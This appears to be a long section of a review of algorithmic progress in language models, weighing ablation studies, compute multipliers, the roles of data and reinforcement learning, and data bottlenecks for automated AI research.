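Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise scores without a matching rise in general ability. To test this, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress. The difference was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size. This is mildly reassuring, but a company can train for a test without publishing its score, and 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

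### Better laboratories and bigger budgets

The 2024 formula also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good on any given date. In reality some laboratories are ahead of others, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could distort the result. Leaving out parameters and irreducible loss for simplicity, the true relationship for a given model would be

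$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta\big[\ln D + g_D (Y - Y_0) + \epsilon\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is how much better or worse the developer's methods are than the average for that date. The fitted formula leaves out $\epsilon$. That does no harm if $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the amount of text $D$, but developers choose $D$ knowing how good their methods are.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, which makes $\beta$ too large and the rate of progress $g_D$ too small. Both errors reverse if laboratories with better methods use less text, which could happen if they can beat their rivals without much of it. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 0.45 a year, a correlation of 0.5 between methods and text lowered the estimate to 0.165, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 0.93. The sizes of these errors depend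 on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

In DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, where every model used the same methods, $\beta$ was about 0.37. The 2024 formula gives 0.04, about nine times smaller. Whitfill's first-pass estimate from this gap is that the paper overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, which is a gain of about 12% a year rather than a factor of 2.7.

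That would remove most of the measured progress, but the correction is doubtful. Ho and colleagues noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of budgets in their data, over which the two exponents are hard to tell apart. Whitfill accepts that the results could differ for many other reasons. A gain of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with comparisons that don't use $\beta$. Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain by retraining models. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. So the ninefold correction is probably too large, though the published confidence intervals are certainly too narrow, because they don't account for this problem.

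### Amodei's compute multipliers

People inside AI companies can see improvements that never reach a public dataset. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Small ones of about 1.2 times are frequent, medium ones of about 2 times are occasional, and very large ones of about 10 times are rare. Amodei guessed that together they came to about 4 times a year. One medium discovery and four small ones would produce that rate, since $2 \times 1.2^4$ is 4.1. For comparison, he cited 1.68 times a year from a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI, which is close to the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain.

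Byrnes doubts the figure of 4. He takes Amodei to mean that methods improved at least 3,000-fold over seven years of work on transformers. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10-fold, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He suspects that much of the rest comes from using hardware better, which he thinks Amodei counts twice. For example, a company might buy chips that can calculate with less precise numbers and adapt its training program so that the model performs almost as well, which makes training 1.3 times cheaper. An insider might record this as a 1.3-fold improvement in algorithms, while an outsider has already counted the same saving as better hardware.

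The charge is plausible, because Amodei's example measures the saving in dollars and he includes gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware. His figure of 4 therefore isn't comparable with estimates based on FLOP. But Byrnes inferred the figure of 3,000. Amodei gave 4 as a guess for "today" and said that progress had probably sped up, so the rate over the seven years could be much lower. Amodei also knows of unpublished results that Byrnes cannot check.

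Byrnes offers one comparison that doesn't depend on private records. Nanochat, a small language model by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years works out to 1.9 times a year. It includes gains from better training text and better use of the chips. This rate is lower than every estimate for language models in the table, but it comes from a single, very small model, and discoveries that help mainly in large training runs would have little effect at that scale.

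## Which discoveries account for the measured gains

Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods were worth 22,000 times more compute by 2023. If so, the gains from individual discoveries should multiply to something near that number, but it isn't obvious how they could. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, look fairly similar as algorithms. Yet at his best guess of a tenfold gain a year, they should differ in efficiency by a factor of a million.

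Gundlach and colleagues at FutureTech, an MIT research group, tested discoveries individually. In very small models, these discoveries together improved efficiency less than 10-fold. They argue that most of the rest of the measured gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, because both help more at larger compute budgets.

### Swapping out one component at a time

An ablation removes one component of a working system, or replaces it with an older version, to measure how much that component contributes. The team started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained it on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability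 of about 1 in 200.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of a layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each parameter | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a non-linear function in the feed-forward network | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17 |
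| RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Every gain is below 2. These are roughly the sizes of Amodei's small and medium multipliers.

The combined gain, however, was smaller than the product of the individual gains. The team also built an early transformer, close to the 2017 design, by reversing four changes at once: the function in the feed-forward network, the normalization, the position embeddings and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as this early version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, it should have been 21.7 times as efficient, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so the shortfall in the first comparison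 mostly explains the shortfall in the second.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model are suited to one another, so putting one old part into it may do more harm than that part did in the old design, as a 1910s engine would in a modern car. If so, multiplying separately measured gains, as an AI company might do with its internal experiments, overestimates total progress.

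But the size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. A direct comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Sanderson and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, also found that the combined gain was very close to the product of the separate gains.

Some discoveries are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other papers. These credited mixture-of-experts layers with a factor of about 2, better datasets with about 3, and better ways of cutting text into tokens with about 1.6. Multiplying these three factors by 7.9 gives 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues.

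### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. If so, the old and new methods would be parallel lines on a chart of loss against compute, with logarithmic scales and the irreducible loss subtracted. If the new method's line is steeper, the gap between the lines grows with the budget, and so does the saving.

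The algebra is short. Suppose the reducible loss (the part that more compute can remove) is $aC^{-p}$ for a transformer and $bC^{-q}$ for an LSTM. To match a transformer trained with $C$ FLOP, the LSTM needs $C_{\text{LSTM}}$ FLOP, where

$$b\,C_{\text{LSTM}}^{-q} = a\,C^{-p}$$

Solving for $C_{\text{LSTM}}$ and dividing by $C$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,p/q - 1}$$

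If $p$ and $q$ are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. If $p$ is larger, the gain keeps growing for as long as both scaling laws hold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the slopes by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about $10^{15}$ FLOP. The advantage grew to 29 times at a loss of 4.4, which takes about 30 times as much compute. Extending the two lines to the training budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

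The scaling lines for the early and modern transformers were almost parallel, so the changes between them gave about the same gain at every compute budget tested. The same was true of switching from the older optimiser to Adam. Of the changes tested, only the switch from LSTMs to transformers clearly changed the slope.

The estimate of the gain from Chinchilla scaling comes from a calculation rather than from training models. It assumes that the Chinchilla formula correctly predicts loss, and it measures how much compute a developer wastes by following the 2020 scaling rule instead of the Chinchilla rule. As budgets grow, the saving first shrinks and then rises, because the two rules' recommendations are closest within the range of budgets tested in 2020. The saving is less than tenfold for most budgets between $10^{16}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

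### How two discoveries make up 88%

The team then extrapolated its results to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, calculating each one's share of the total requires logarithms. A 100-fold gain equals two successive 10-fold gains, so it should count twice as much as one of them.

| Step | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
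|---|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to an early transformer that follows the 2020 rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer and Chinchilla scaling therefore account for 88% of the total. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from mixture of experts, for which the team assumed a factor of 2. The other changes they tested between the early and modern transformers contribute only a factor of 1.33 in the ablations, or about 4% of the total.

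The 91% cited in much commentary comes from the paper's first version and is the share of a 21,400-fold total gain for 2025 budgets. For 2023, the first version gave a share of 89% of a 6,930-fold gain. The revision halved the 2023 total but barely changed the share.

A gain of 3,360 times over the 11 years from 2012 is about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.7 in the study by Ho and colleagues. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better datasets and tokenization could account for a factor of 4.8 of that gap, if the estimates above are right and still apply at this scale.

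The budget for 2023 is also low compared with the largest models, because it follows the trend for notable models in general. Gopher had already used almost 40 times as much compute in 2021. At Gopher's budget, the same extrapolation would give the transformer a larger gain and a larger share.

The 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling is less certain than the total. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the saving at this budget is only about 1.5 times. The total is the same with either figure, because the team measured transformers that already divided their compute budgets well. The gain for a transformer under the 2020 rule is that measured gain divided by the calculated waste. If the waste were 1.5 instead of 3.7, the transformer's gain would be about 870 instead of 352, and the two together would still make up 88%.

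The LSTMs in the comparison never followed the 2020 rule, so Chinchilla scaling only recovers efficiency that transformers lost by following it. If the 2020 rule had been correct, the whole 88% would be credited to one discovery, the transformer.

### The same models can show fast progress or none

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The models differ only in training compute, which grows at the historical rate of 4.2 times a year. The table starts from a gain of 1,000 over an LSTM, a round number chosen for illustration. A dense transformer is one without a mixture of experts.

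| Year | Training compute (first year = 1) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |

In this example, efficiency grows by 63% a year when the baseline is the LSTM and not at all when it is the dense transformer. Both figures are correct. Nobody has discovered anything since the first year, so the growth relative to the LSTM comes entirely from applying more compute to a method whose advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. If the baseline were the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, the growth rate for the same models would change from year to year.

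Leading models got bigger every year, so the transformer's advantage over older methods rose every year too. In a study that compares models from different dates, this growth can easily look like the steady discovery of better algorithms.

Holding compute constant is one way to separate the two. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the first version's numbers give a 155-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 for training runs of $10^{18}$ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold if budgets follow their historical growth. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months at constant compute, rather than every 7. Even at this slower rate, almost all of the gain comes from the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers.

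The rate is much lower when measured from an early transformer that already splits its compute well between model size and data. In the current version's numbers, all later changes to architecture and training methods gave a 2.6-fold gain by 2023, or 17% a year over six years. This figure leaves out better data, but it is more relevant than 63% for someone who already uses transformers and wants to know how much recent inventions have added.

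### A second attempt to sort the discoveries

Sanderson and colleagues also sorted discoveries by whether their gains depend on compute. They call a discovery compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until large amounts of compute are used. They estimated gains from published results, then tested five of the discoveries in nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2.

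The models had about 50 million or 110 million parameters, and each trained for 50,000 steps. The baseline had none of the five discoveries. The study measured gains by the number of steps each modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a modified model never reached that loss, the study compared how long it and the baseline took to reach the modified model's best loss, which gives a gain below 1.

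| Discovery | Their classification | Gain estimated from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Keys and values shared between heads | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
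| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | – | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The paper's main experimental result is a combined gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model, where multiplying the three separate gains would give 3.65. In the larger model, the measured combined gain was 1.80 times, and multiplying the separate gains would give 1.92. These discoveries therefore interfered with one another much less than the ones in the MIT experiments appeared to.

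The results fit the classification poorly. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings should have helped about equally in both models, but both gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the discoveries would help little in a large model. It may not continue, because the runs stopped early. Fully training a full-sized nanoGPT takes around 600,000 steps, and a method that speeds up the first part of training may not shorten the full run by the same proportion.

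The reported gains of the two supposedly dependent methods rose with model size, but both stayed below the baseline. These gains are also inconsistent with the published losses. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition means a gain above 1, but the table lists 0.96 and 0.93. FlashAttention calculates the same thing as ordinary attention, so its gain of 1.06 in the smaller model is probably noise. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend with errors like these.

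Some of the estimates from published results don't measure savings in FLOP either. The estimate of 11 for mixture of experts compares the GPU hours needed to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which were trained on different chips and differed in many ways besides the use of mixture of experts. The estimate of 7 is better evidence because it comes from comparing models that used the same number of FLOP per token.

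### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers conclude that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They disagree most about mixture of experts, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as dependent on compute and Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant factor of 2. Neither team tested it. Forethought agrees with Sanderson and colleagues and cites two later scaling studies. One estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and in both the gain increases with compute. The revised MIT paper accepts that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts may depend on scale, but says they fall outside the period it studies.

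If mixture of experts gives a 7-fold gain at the 2023 budget instead of a 2-fold gain, the total gain rises from 3,360-fold to about 12,000-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling then account for 76% of it, and mixture of experts for 21%. That makes three large discoveries instead of two, but the many small ones still contribute only about 3%.

The papers also report different results for the small improvements. In the MIT experiments, the package of changes that included rotary embeddings and a newer form of normalization gave about the same gain at every scale. In the nanoGPT runs, the gains from rotary embeddings and layer normalization fell as scale increased. However, the nanoGPT baseline had no normalization, while the early transformer in the MIT experiments already had it. Forethought mentions filtering training text as another improvement whose gain may shrink with scale. One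 study found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

Sanderson and colleagues suggest that discoveries depend on compute when they change the attention mechanism, though they acknowledge that the pattern could be a coincidence. Mixture of experts doesn't fit this theory well, because it replaces the feed-forward network rather than attention.

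### How much weight the small experiments can bear

The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the figure is for a budget 100,000 times larger. The gain grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.2 times, so the gain rises roughly as $C^{0.34}$, and ten times the compute about doubles it. A small error in the LSTM's slope is enough to move that exponent to 0.24 or 0.44. Over the range from $10^{16}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, this would change the answer by a factor of about four in either direction.

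In the paper's own sensitivity analysis, allowing for errors in the fitted scaling laws gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, and more pessimistic assumptions widen the range to between 17 and 2.16 million times. So the closeness of 3,360 to Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is weak evidence that either number is right.

The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study of a model with 10 million parameters. All their LSTMs had a single layer, whatever their size, and were trained to learn from only 32 tokens of text at a time, compared with 128 for the transformers. They lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning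 off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Other improvements that large could remain, and if they mattered more in bigger LSTMs, the slopes would be closer than they appear.

Two other estimates of the transformer's gain together give some reason to suspect that the MIT extrapolation of 77 times for 2017 budgets is too high. The original translation tests support only a gain of more than about 5 times. Ho and colleagues estimate 7.2 times, with a confidence interval entirely below 77. Neither comparison is exact, because translation is a different task and Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't allow the gain to grow as the MIT experiments suggest it does.

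The share of progress due to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling depends less on the estimate of the transformer's gain than the total does. If the transformer's gain at the 2023 budget were ten times smaller, at 35, the total would drop to about 340. The two discoveries would still account for 84% of it, because the other tested discoveries contribute so little.

The low figure for the other discoveries is therefore the more important one to check, and it may be too low. FLOP savings measured in a tiny model don't capture all the benefits of these changes. Several of them make training more stable, which matters most in long, expensive runs that might otherwise fail. Adam, for example, was only 1.67 times as efficient as SGD with 64 short passages per update, but the team found it almost impossible to scale up transformers that used SGD with more than 128. Large training runs spread huge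 batches over thousands of chips, so Adam's practical value could be far greater. Using the 2.7 from individual runs instead of the fitted 1.33 would also double the contribution of the changes since 2017.

The experiments don't cover discoveries made after 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models. Ho points out in his Epoch AI post that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Discoveries that only become more valuable as budgets rise can't explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

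### A few large discoveries and many small ones

The evidence suggests that a few large discoveries account for more of the gains from language model architecture and training methods up to 2023 than a steady stream of improvements does. Researchers published improvements continually, but those still used in modern models mostly reduce compute by less than half each, and in the MIT tests their combined saving was much smaller than their separate savings implied. The smooth exponential trend in efficiency probably comes more from rising budgets than from a regular supply of new ideas.

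Counting the transformer as a single discovery is generous, though, because most of its parts already existed. An ablation that compares a complete transformer with an LSTM attributes all of their value to 2017. If researchers had added these parts to an LSTM one at a time, progress might have looked more gradual. No experiment has yet divided the transformer's scale-dependent gain among its components, so nobody knows whether the steeper slope comes from one component or the whole combination.

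The record also contains too few large discoveries to estimate well how often they occur: one new architecture in 11 years, the correction of a two-year-old mistake, and perhaps mixture of experts. The next large discovery could as easily take two years as twenty.

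## The part played by data and post-training

The MIT team trained every model in its ablations on web text and took its factor of about 3 for better datasets from other papers. Its experiments therefore couldn't test whether much of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data. Forecasters often subtract the effect of compute from total progress and call the rest "algorithmic". Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that better data makes up a large part of that remainder. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls Millidge's argument the best he knows of for this view.

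### Filtering, synthetic data and distillation

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger dataset that was much closer to the tasks developers test models on. He bases this judgement on experience, not measurements.

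Developers improve training data by filtering web pages, often with a small model that scores each page for quality. They also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and use existing models to write synthetic data, such as large numbers of math problems with solutions that a program has checked.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that came next in a text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which has 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

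The distilled model took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, its teacher, which is a 33-fold gain if BERT's own training is left out. Training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation also can't produce abilities beyond those of the best available teacher by copying alone.

A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that distillation gives small models a one-time gain, after which they only keep pace with large ones. Byrnes replied that better teachers keep producing better students, so a 40-billion-parameter model with a new teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter model with an old one. Distillation can therefore keep reducing the model size needed for a given level of ability, but only if something else improves the teachers.

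The data explanation also fits the benchmark estimates of 6 to 20 times a year better than it fits the lower 2024 figure, which Ho and colleagues based on loss. Byrnes expects better training data to lower that loss only slightly, because data aimed at math or exam questions does little to help a model predict ordinary text.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Researchers published a small-scale experiment like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger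 and more carefully filtered.

The researchers trained all 49 combinations at $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and measured how performance rose with compute between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. For each combination and compute budget, they looked for the best split between model size and amount of training text. They scored each model by its average on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would have been a poor measure for models trained on different text.

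| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Dataset only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The separate gains from data and recipes are for a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 65% of their product and recipes for 35%.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in test scores across the grid, and the rest includes noise. The savings in compute, however, would multiply to a factor of 44 if they were independent, and the combined gain was only about 15. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the 2025 dataset alone cuts the necessary budget to less than $10^{18}$ FLOP, where a newer recipe may help less.

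The result may not carry over to large models. The largest runs in the experiment used about 1/50,000 as much compute as Gopher. A small model has little capacity to spare, so junk in its training text does more damage. Companies also train large models on so much text that, after strict filtering, they would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times.

Small runs may also understate the value of recipes. Many changes to model design matter because they stop large runs from failing, running out of memory or taking too long, and those problems may never arise in a small run. The researchers regard preventing these problems as the main contribution of better recipes.

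The choice of tests affects the data result too. The Pile, a later and more varied dataset, did worse than OpenWebText. Its patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings probably help little with multiple-choice questions. "Better data" in this experiment therefore partly means data that resembles the test. But the experiment also leaves out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, so it could miss large gains from data.

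The estimated gain from methods is larger in a competition with a fixed dataset. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the nanoGPT speedrun, whose contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as they can. They achieved a total gain of roughly 30 times over a GPT-2-style baseline, eight times the gain from recipes in the crossed experiment. But some of the winning tricks work only at one model size, and contestants have had two years to tune everything to a single target.

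Gundlach also doubts that the text improved as much as it seems. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational pages, while GPT-2 had processed perhaps 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably repeated a small dataset about ten times, and Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach guesses that better text, for a dataset of the same size, gave a gain of only 2 to 4 times. The rest came from using text well, including Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and data.

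Small-scale estimates range from about 2 to 12 times for data and about 4 to 30 times for methods. They support Millidge's claim that data was a major cause, but don't establish that it was the largest.

### Dividing nanochat's 600-fold saving

Karpathy's comparison of nanochat with GPT-2, which Willison (2026) quotes, uses CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving in training cost like this:

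| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation, such as FlashAttention | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to 600. He offers them as one plausible breakdown and did not check it in detail.

The hardware factor is the easiest to verify. In 2019, Google rented out a device with four of its TPU v3 chips, capable of 420 trillion operations per second, for $8 an hour. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour for each H100, which can do about 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers. That is 6.3 times as many operations per dollar. Gundlach gets 11 times, mainly because he uses a top speed of nearly 2,000 trillion for the H100.

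One direct comparison for data comes from the public leaderboard for Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), which records how long each successive version takes to train a model that matches GPT-2. In March 2026, a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup. The two previous entries, which changed the model size, number format and batch size, had together produced only a 1.10-fold speedup. A little of the saving from ClimbMix came from stopping closer to the target, since the new model scored slightly lower than its predecessor, though still above GPT-2.

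A gain of 1.37 is still far below Byrnes's figure of 8, which covers the whole change from GPT-2's Reddit links to a curated educational collection and applies to tests of knowledge and reasoning. Comparing the two models on predicting random web pages would probably show a smaller gain from data.

### What reinforcement learning added

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. For problems with checkable answers, a simple version works as follows:

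1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It changes the parameters to make attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each correct attempt 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

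OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained in this way to write out long reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Anson Ho wrote with a colleague, Berg, in 2025, expresses the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve $S(C)$ that gives the benchmark score of earlier GPT models as a function of pretraining compute $C$. They then calculated

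$$\text{gain} = \frac{S^{-1}(s_{\text{reasoning}})}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

The ratio is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, divided by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9 times. Across three science and math benchmarks, and for a similar pair of Anthropic models, most estimates fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

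Those figures leave out the large increase in compute that the reasoning models used for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain, in logarithmic terms, to training and half to the longer thinking. A developer can change the part due to longer thinking by adjusting a setting, so the model has no single multiplier.

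The gain also varies by task. With the longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on competition math as on the science questions. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and it hardly helped with guessing where a photo was taken or writing fiction. A gain as large as 100 may correspond to a pretraining run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for it.

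Newer evidence shows the same unevenness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change could easily have been missed.

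No reliable yearly rate of progress exists for post-training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it. Dividing the gains between algorithms and data is also somewhat arbitrary, because the two can depend on each other. A large stock of math problems with checked answers became much more useful once developers had a method that could learn from them, and that method can't work without such problems.

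### Data work as a task for automated researchers

If data drove much of past progress, automated research would not need a steady supply of ideas like the transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that many past improvements to datasets look like work that automated researchers could do by experiment. They could change a filter, train a model, test it, and keep whatever helps.

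A nanochat run now costs about $48, so trying 1,000 versions of a dataset at that scale would cost about $48,000. AI agents already do some work of this kind. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, lists an automated system's speed-ups to nanochat among its anecdotal evidence of agents contributing to AI research. Cheap tests are less useful if the best dataset for a small model is not the best for a large one, and the crossed experiment gives some reason to expect this.

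Ho sees better data as another possible route to an intelligence explosion. If past gains came mostly from discoveries that help at larger compute budgets, a fixed stock of chips would be a serious constraint, though better data might partly avoid this. Epoch AI raises the possibility of a software intelligence explosion driven by better reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with software to attempt them in and a way to score the results. Ho doesn't know how far this could go, and some data improvements may depend on scale too.

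### Could data become the bottleneck?

Much of the recent improvement in data came from people. Companies filtered human writing, hired specialists to demonstrate their work, and built environments from software that people had written. To surpass its human sources, an AI system would have to produce better data than any that exists. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that this requirement would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

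Davidson is least worried about the quantity of data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same text in many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem, but he thinks AI could still improve it by spending more time on each demonstration, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both methods require compute that copying from human experts does not.

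He also describes a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the transformer from a huge number of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist for the new design. Models that need many examples to learn a concept might then become worse at research just after a breakthrough, until they had generated enough material of their own or learned to use fewer examples.

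Davidson argues that these obstacles would make every stage harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

The conclusion depends on the proportion staying constant. If the first advance took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Likewise, needing 50% more effort at every stage leaves the returns to research, $r$, unchanged, but losing one source of progress lowers them. In the crossed experiment, recipes alone improved efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year, compared with 1.57 for recipes and data together. On a logarithmic scale that is about half the rate,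 so if data stopped improving and the same effort produced only the recipe gains, $r$ would also fall by about half. Davidson expects data to keep improving beyond the human level, and reinforcement learning provides some evidence that it can, but mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

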